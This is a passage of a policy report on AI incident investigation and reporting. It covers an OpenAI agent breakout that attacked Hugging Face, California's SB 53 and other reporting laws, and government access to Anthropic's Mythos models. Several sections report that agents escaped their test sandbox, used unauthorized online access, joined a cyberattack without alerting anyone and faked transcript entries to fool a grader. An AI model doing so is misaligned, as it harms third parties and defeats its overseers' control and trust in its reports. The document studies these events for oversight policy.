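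Aviation offers a useful comparison. After an airliner crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, sets the scope of the inquiry and can subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer provide expertise but don't choose the questions. The board isn't completely open, since it releases transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio. It also isn't especially fast, and usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month but takes a year or more to finish the final one. By that standard, the report of 26 August was a very detailed preliminary report. The board would have gone on to examine the company's decisions too, but these investigators' work ended with OpenAI's last invitation.

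No American agency has an equivalent role for AI, although the EU's AI Office can request information from model developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not decided what counts as an AI incident, who should investigate one or how long an investigation should take. A new agency would need qualified staff as well as legal powers, and it would probably have to compete with METR and the AI companies to hire them.

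### How the findings entered the policy debate

OpenAI answered the House members' letter on 31 August, partly by pointing to the outside report. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the letter, replied two days later. Casar (2026) cited the investigators' findings about the 1,200 agents, the 700 attackers and the lack of any warning to a human as signs that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested. He also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. The investigation gave Congress much better evidence, but it also let OpenAI offer a report in place of the raw records.

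Casar's summary is slightly harsher than the evidence. He writes that agents tampered with their records to avoid detection, but doesn't mention that the agents were trying to deceive an automated grader. He also says that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI did pause some of them for about two days after the second alert.

His unanswered questions closely match the limits of the investigation. He asks how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized internet access, how the company had classified their risks before the test, what happened to the data the models took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency. He also wants the exact instructions and scoring rules given to the agents, which both reports describe without publishing. He gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer in full.

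In their November paper on what auditors need, Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach, which they say triggered no mandatory report. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike, but to advise OpenAI and its lawyers. Goyal and colleagues argue that the investigation's terms, which were six days, seven questions and no access to the main model, show that even a serious incident has not settled how much authority an outside auditor should have.

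## Incident records: public databases and confidential reports to the state

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because the two companies announced it. For other AI incidents, policymakers have two kinds of records. Public databases mostly collect cases that journalists have already covered. California requires developers to report the most serious incidents to a state agency and exempts those reports from public-records law, and New York will soon do the same.

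### How the public databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news story. An editor decides whether it describes harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. If it does, the editor either gives the event a new number or adds the link to an existing incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents Monitor. The articles come from a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Machine-learning models pick out the articles about AI, classify them and group those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, which is one reason its total is so much larger.

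| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Passed 1,000 numbered incidents in 2025 | Many thousands of incidents and hazards since 2014 |
| Delay after the first news story | Days to months, depending on the editors | Usually days |
| Reuse | Free copies of the database, with credit expected | The OECD generally lets people reuse its own material with credit |
| News articles | Publishers keep the copyright | Publishers keep the copyright |

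A ministry can count the entries in either collection for itself, but to check them it has to read the source articles, some of which are behind paywalls. A team that wants to reclassify every case with its own software needs the full texts, which may mean paying a news service. Cases reported only in a subscription trade journal or a small local paper are easy to miss, as are those the English-language press does not cover.

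The longest delays in recording an incident usually come before the first news story about it. In May 2026, AI agents hijacked a German website, but Reuters did not connect OpenAI to the incident until early September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A database built on news reports could not have made that connection for more than three months, however fast its editors or software worked.

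### What a rising count can show

Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could mean that AI did more harm or that journalists covered a larger share of the harm. If they had covered 20 of every 100 harmful events in 2023 and 31 of every 100 in 2024, the count would have risen by about as much with no change in the harm. And if the use of AI doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about 22%.

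The count also depends on how the databases work. It rises when an editor clears a backlog of old cases, and a change in the OECD's software can alter how many articles qualify. A single fake video and a faulty system that affected thousands of people may each get one entry. Coverage can also fall while harm grows, because news outlets are less likely to report a voice-cloning fraud once such frauds are common.

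For these reasons, the databases are much better as collections of cases than as measures of frequency. A legislator can use them to show that a kind of failure has happened, and often how, which is enough to justify a hearing, but can't use them to tell whether the failure is becoming more common.

Incidents inside companies are the hardest to find this way. When a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in May, no outsider had been harmed or knew about it, so journalists had nothing to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from July, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it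 once fought*. Counting incidents by news date would have shown a sudden wave, although some were older events that had only just been disclosed.

### What California requires

Mandatory reporting is meant to capture incidents that journalists can't reach. California's law grew partly out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report suggested that the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The legislature chose a confidential system instead.

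The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

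- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

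A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

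The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as secure.

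Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This may be the most useful part of the law for learning about unreleased models, because developers must report even when nothing has gone wrong. But the law restricts access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such a limit. The legislature's stated reason was that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't cite trade secrets, although officials must "strongly consider" them, along with security risks,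 before sharing an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The law doesn't give officials similar permission to share the internal-use summaries.

Companies may redact the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish, such as their safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company makes the redactions itself, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, but it must describe the character of each one and give the legal ground for it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years.

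From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Reports to the legislature are normally public, and this one will be the only regular account of the incidents that most people, and most policymakers outside the state government, can expect to see.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An agency that has received no reports can't easily tell whether no incidents have happened or nobody has reported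 them. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face breach

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The most careful analysis of whether OpenAI had to report it is Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), which finds the answer "far from clear" and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to do so.

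| Type of incident | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, causing death or injury | Agents took credentials and private data, and nobody has reported an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight, but the known damage was far below $1 billion | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but without injury | No |
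| Deception of the developer | Agents escaped their test environment and some faked records | Disputed |

The definition ties catastrophic risk to mass casualties or enormous damage. On the second type, someone could still argue that the risk materialized as soon as the agents attacked another company, and that any resulting harm counts, but this reading is strained.

Only the fourth type is a serious candidate, and all of its parts have to apply at once. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since the agents broke OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. The agents might also simply have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR's outside investigators reported faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts,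 which makes deception much easier to argue.

The deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The faked entries targeted an automated test grader, which may not count as a control. The agents clearly subverted a control when they escaped their test environment, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't obviously deceptive. OpenAI could therefore admit both the deception and the escape but argue that the agents didn't use deception to escape.

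Commentators disagree about whether the exception for evaluations applies. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Goyal and colleagues describe the law as covering only model behaviour outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not an unexpected attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, because the exception covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" there means deceiving the developer. If every evaluation counted, a company could avoid the duty for almost anything that went wrong during testing.

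Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach did limited monetary damage and was far from causing mass injury. They add that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences to some extent. However, about 700 agents joined an unsupervised cyberattack, a kind of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and none alerted a human. This requirement can be met even if no harm has occurred.

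OpenAI had a defensible case for not filing a report in July, but the argument that it had to file became stronger after the investigators published. Snow gave his view 16 days before they did. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the deception clause. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation of the breach and may take a different view.

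A duty to report would have made little difference to what outsiders learned. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its own agents, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. The report could have been shorter than the announcement, and the public could not have requested a copy. If developers took the same view of the year's other breakouts, California's first annual summary might list no incidents for 2026.

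### New York's law and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four types of critical safety incident almost word for word. Illinois's law SB 315 also uses them.

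The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system. LegiScan, a legislation tracker, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in *US HB9925* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

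| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Referred to committees in July 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
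| Stolen weights or loss of control without injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Access to incident reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Only staff with a specific need to know, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Anonymized summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly, the first by January 2028 |
| Highest penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

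New York will learn about incidents sooner than California, but not about more of them, at least at first. Its new office has more freedom to share what it receives, because it may pass on summaries of internal-use risks as well as incident reports. The office may also consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including what happened after an incident. New York's system could therefore become more open without a new law.

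The federal bill would widen the definition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that term. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents broke the rules by going online. If its staff had known enough by then to suspect a loss of control, a report would have been due under the bill on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's security leaders didn't yet know about the message board, so the company might well have decided that it had nothing to report.

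A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the full version to the Under Secretary, so at least one agency could judge whether the redactions were justified. California requires companies only to keep the full version.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. A wider federal definition would help more policymakers than three narrow state ones, but states couldn't try a more public system if the federal one turned out to be too secretive.

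At least one company, OpenAI, now wants stricter rules than it once did. It opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September. A single national rule would also suit a company that faces different deadlines in different states.

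### The case for confidential reports

Companies are likely to tell an agency more if they don't expect the information to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Confidentiality matters even though California requires companies to report incidents, because the required report is only a few lines long. A company that expects publicity can comply with the law and still leave out almost everything an official would need to understand an incident, such as the agents' instructions, the design of the test environment and any earlier warnings.

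Security is another reason to keep reports confidential. A detailed report might describe a flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed, or show an intruder how much the company has worked out. Hugging Face, for example, would not have wanted its weak points described in a public register while it was still locking the agents out.

Arnold and Llerena want much more reporting but accept that companies need clear rules on confidentiality. They would let a company send a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a fuller account later. They also suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and combine reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems.

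### The case for publication

If agents at one company learn to reach the internet through an internal software service, agents elsewhere may do the same. Engineers at other companies can't read a confidential report filed with a California state agency, so they may not know there is a weakness to fix. The agency might warn them, but it would first have to recognize which details mattered.

Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could ask them only because the discussion was public. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Goyal's co-authors, who wants harmful events reported so that government and the public can learn as the technology develops.

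Publication also lets people judge the agency. If the Office of Emergency Services received a serious report and did nothing, voters and most legislators would have no way to find out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. But other states, Congress and foreign governments will also make policy, and under the current rules the evidence reaches them only if California's officials send it or it is included in the annual summary.

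### What aviation keeps secret

Aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme for half a century, and it began because a warning was not shared. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, a TWA airliner hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after the same misunderstanding on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

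The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports a year. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

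NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish much of what is left. Anyone can search an online database of reports, many in the words of the person who was there. NASA also issues a monthly newsletter with lessons from recent cases and alerts people who can fix hazards. It warns that the reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. The AI databases have the same problem, and a confidential scheme for AI wouldn't remove it.

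Aviation strongly supports the argument that confidentiality encourages candour, but it justifies less secrecy than California's law imposes. Pilots speak freely because NASA conceals their identities, and the public can still read what happened. SB 53 keeps both the company and the event secret, except for what appears in the annual summary. It also lacks the protection that encourages pilots to report, because nothing in it stops the attorney general from using a company's report against that company.

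Aviation gives the most confidentiality to near misses and publishes the most about disasters. The National Transportation Safety Board's public accident reports identify the flight and the airline. California does almost the reverse for AI incidents. Most of its reportable incidents involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, yet the reports are exempt from disclosure, and most near misses do not have to be reported.

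A direct copy of NASA's scheme would not work for AI developers, because there are so few of them. A reader can learn little about which pilot wrote one report among 100,000. But anyone who followed the news would recognize OpenAI in a report that AI agents had left a hacking test and broken into a model-sharing website, even with every name removed. To protect anonymity, an agency might have to cut so much that nobody could learn anything from the rest.

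Delaying publication would be more practical. The agency could keep a report confidential until the company had fixed the weakness, then publish an account that named the company but left out any details that would still help an attacker. The security argument for confidentiality is strong for the first few weeks and much weaker afterwards. OpenAI and the outside investigators both published long accounts of the Hugging Face breach about six weeks after it ended. Delayed publication would encourage candour less, because companies would know that they would eventually be named. A fixed delay and some protection from penalties for honest reports might partly offset this.

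NASA's model fits individual employees better than companies. Frontier developers employ thousands of engineers, so one of them could often describe an agent that nearly escaped without being identified, and sometimes without identifying the employer. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who has seen something odd and worrying would often not meet these conditions.

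Another bill in Congress comes closer to the aviation scheme. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme under NIST, the federal standards agency, to collect reports of AI flaws and failures in a national database. NIST, like NASA, sets no penalties for the people who would report. The programme would still need to persuade employees, many of whom have signed confidentiality agreements, that their employers couldn't identify them.

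## Unequal government access: Claude Mythos, testing institutes and cryptography findings

Governments usually need a developer's consent to test an unreleased AI model. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a developer from giving other governments that consent. As a result, some governments had evidence about dangerous models months before others. The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos series, whose models are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

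### How the EU got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of organizations in the programme at about 200, including the US government. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its results in April.

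The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September for access to Claude Mythos. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months, so they would have begun in April.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organizations, and the EU starts negotiating | Anthropic |
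| About 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners, and promises ENISA access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| By 13 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic halts both new models | US government |
| 19 June | Some companies still have Mythos Preview, but ENISA is cut off | US government |
| 27 June | Anthropic may restore Mythos 5 to certain US organizations | US government |
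| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 but cannot use the newer Mythos 5.1 | Unclear |

Constantin writes that the June order cut ENISA off. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic had promised the agency access three months before September but had not yet provided it. The order therefore probably blocked access ENISA was expecting rather than interrupting tests already under way.

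The Commerce Department cited national security. Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a possible jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. If that was the reason, the danger may have been real, but the order was poorly suited to it. A jailbreak works for users of any nationality, and ENISA was waiting for a different product, which Anthropic gave only to partners it had approved. The department may have singled out foreign nationals only because American export law distinguishes by nationality.

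Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) dates the first easing of the order to 27 June, so US organizations had lost the model too. Anthropic probably could not check the nationality of every person who used it. Meanwhile Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, and Cisco confirmed that they still had the older Preview. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, decided who kept access.

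The US government clearly set the limit on access to Mythos Preview for only about two weeks of the EU's five-month wait. For the two months before that, Anthropic alone chose who could test the model. In the remaining eleven weeks, from 27 June to 10 September, either Anthropic or the US government could have been responsible for the delay, or Anthropic and the EU may still have been arguing over terms. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) mentions only several months of discussions between Anthropic and the EU.

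### What European officials had in the meantime

ENISA could study a rival's models while it waited for access to Mythos. EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

OpenAI considered Astra dangerous too. In early September it said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Regnier did not say whether ENISA got those capabilities or a more limited version. Still, OpenAI gave ENISA some access to Astra, so the security risk alone can't explain why the agency waited so long for Mythos.

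European officials could also read what others had published about Mythos Preview. In the UK institute's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

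This was enough for a legislator who needed to know roughly how dangerous the new models were, but much less useful to an agency that had to protect particular systems. The organizations in Glasswing could search their own products for flaws. ENISA could not run Mythos on the software that European hospitals or electricity networks depend on, and even an accurate published score was no substitute for doing so.

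Anthropic had some reason to go slowly. Every organization with access is another place where an attacker could steal that access, and a list of newly found vulnerabilities is useful to criminals until someone fixes them. ENISA also works with 27 member states, so its findings might spread further than a single company's. But Anthropic had accepted the same kind of risk with about 200 organizations, and an agency that coordinates cybersecurity across Europe seems a strong candidate for access.

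The delay also left ENISA a version behind. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) dates the delay from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, but Mythos 5.1 was out by the time ENISA began testing. A promise of access to one named model quickly becomes less useful when the developer releases several a year. Access to each new model on the day the first partners get it would have been more useful.

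The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information from developers, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act and had to negotiate. It was therefore in much the same position as an outside research group, except that it could ask the European Commission to negotiate for it.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

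| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
| Basis of access | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 |
| What it publishes | Some test results, trend reports and research | Some test results and technical guidance |
| Names the models? | Sometimes | In its published comparisons, yes |
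| Who may stop publication? | It holds back proprietary, sensitive and national security material | The agreements' publication terms do not appear to be public |

Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute* reported that the American agreements let the institute assess the capabilities and risks of the companies' models. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. In late 2024 the two institutes used this kind of access to jointly test an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They gave the developers their early findings before each model's release and published reports that named the models.

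The UK institute has not always named the models it tests. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five chatbots identified only by colour. They showed that some widely used models answered expert questions about chemistry and biology and that their safeguards were easy to get past, but not which company's safeguards were weakest. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise concentrates on how fast models in general are improving. But the institute did name Mythos Preview in the results it published in April 2026.

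Anonymous results are a reasonable compromise for some purposes. A company may allow more testing if poor results won't be published under its name, and a legislator deciding whether to regulate a whole industry mainly needs to know what the technology can do. But an official who wants to ask a company to fix a problem needs to know which company's product has it.

In its most prominent evaluation of named models, CAISSI's predecessor found in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the institute needed no agreement and DeepSeek had no say in what it published. To test an unreleased American model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation, and it will need it again for later tests. Even if both kinds of test are equally careful, this difference could leave policymakers knowing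 more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

Like METR, an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid upsetting developers, even if the developers have no written veto. The UK institute said in 2024 that it would publish only part of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Outsiders can't tell from this who decides whether a finding is proprietary. A notice that material had been cut, like METR's, would help, especially if it identified who had asked for the cuts.

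### CAISSI and the White House

A government can also interfere with its own testers. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but on 8 November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The report relies on unnamed sources. It raises concerns about independence but doesn't establish that anyone changed or suppressed a result. The arrangement may have a harmless explanation, since a White House that has to respond to AI emergencies will want to hear quickly from the people who test the models. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to do this, because if CAISI delayed an unwelcome finding, Congress might struggle to learn whether the developer, the institute's director or a presidential adviser had asked for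 the delay.

The UK institute is vulnerable to this problem too, because it is part of a ministry whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Neither government has given its testers the independence that an accident investigator or a national statistics office often has.

The White House has also kept some of its rules private. In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked it to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Such a framework can be published without revealing anything about a particular model, so the security case for secrecy is much weaker than it is for test results. The White House, not the companies, controls the text.

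In December the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that AI companies had committed to responsible conduct in a "White House Accord". Without its text, other policymakers can't tell whether companies are keeping their promises. A senator checking whether a developer had tested a model properly before release would want to know exactly what the developer had promised to do.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may be a more important tester than CAISI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to a "secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's approach sensible, and he notes that no other federal agency has comparable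 technical skill.

He does not name the models or say what was wrong with them. If the account is right, some of the best evidence about dangerous AI now exists only inside the US government and the companies concerned. A model that is never released leaves no public trace, so legislators can't tell whether the government prevented a disaster, overreacted or objected for some other reason. They would learn something even from a yearly count of the models the government had delayed, with the general type of risk, and publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

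### The cryptography findings

The NSA's involvement became public because of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. AI companies had begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and how much they published depended largely on whether anyone was using the affected system.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two findings, so outside experts could check them. Neither affected any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that checking is very easy when an attack runs in a few hours, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. Subtler improvements are harder to check. Even when a computer has checked the proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

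Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government and for some time said nothing publicly. VandeHei says the private conversations took place in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption in everyday use, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

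Two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

The public heard about these findings over one confusing week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers said it was not practical. Two days later, the NSA and two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the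 government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

Government warnings about encryption left many people unsure how worried to be. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to interpret the warnings.

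On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that was meant to calm concerns. It confirmed the discoveries and said they were unrelated to Anthropic's announcement that Monday. It also said the weaknesses did not affect the new official standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

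The statement doesn't mention a pause. It endorses the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with reports that both companies had already stopped. Perhaps the companies wanted to resume and were arguing for that publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to comply. He said on a podcast released the next day that the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when".

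The security risk explains why nobody has published the methods, and most cryptographers would probably accept that for now. It doesn't settle who should decide when to publish, or whether research should stop. According to the available accounts, the companies and the government made the decision about publication together, while the research pause began with a government request. There is no public evidence on whether a company could have refused without consequences.

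### Coordinated disclosure and its time limits

Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for findings that could help attackers. The person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes once the fix is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, since without one it could leave its customers exposed indefinitely without having to admit it.

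Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker produces a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days.

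Harder repairs can take longer. In 2017 researchers privately told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, and the industry kept the flaws secret for about seven months while it prepared changes to operating systems. The news leaked a few days before the planned announcement.

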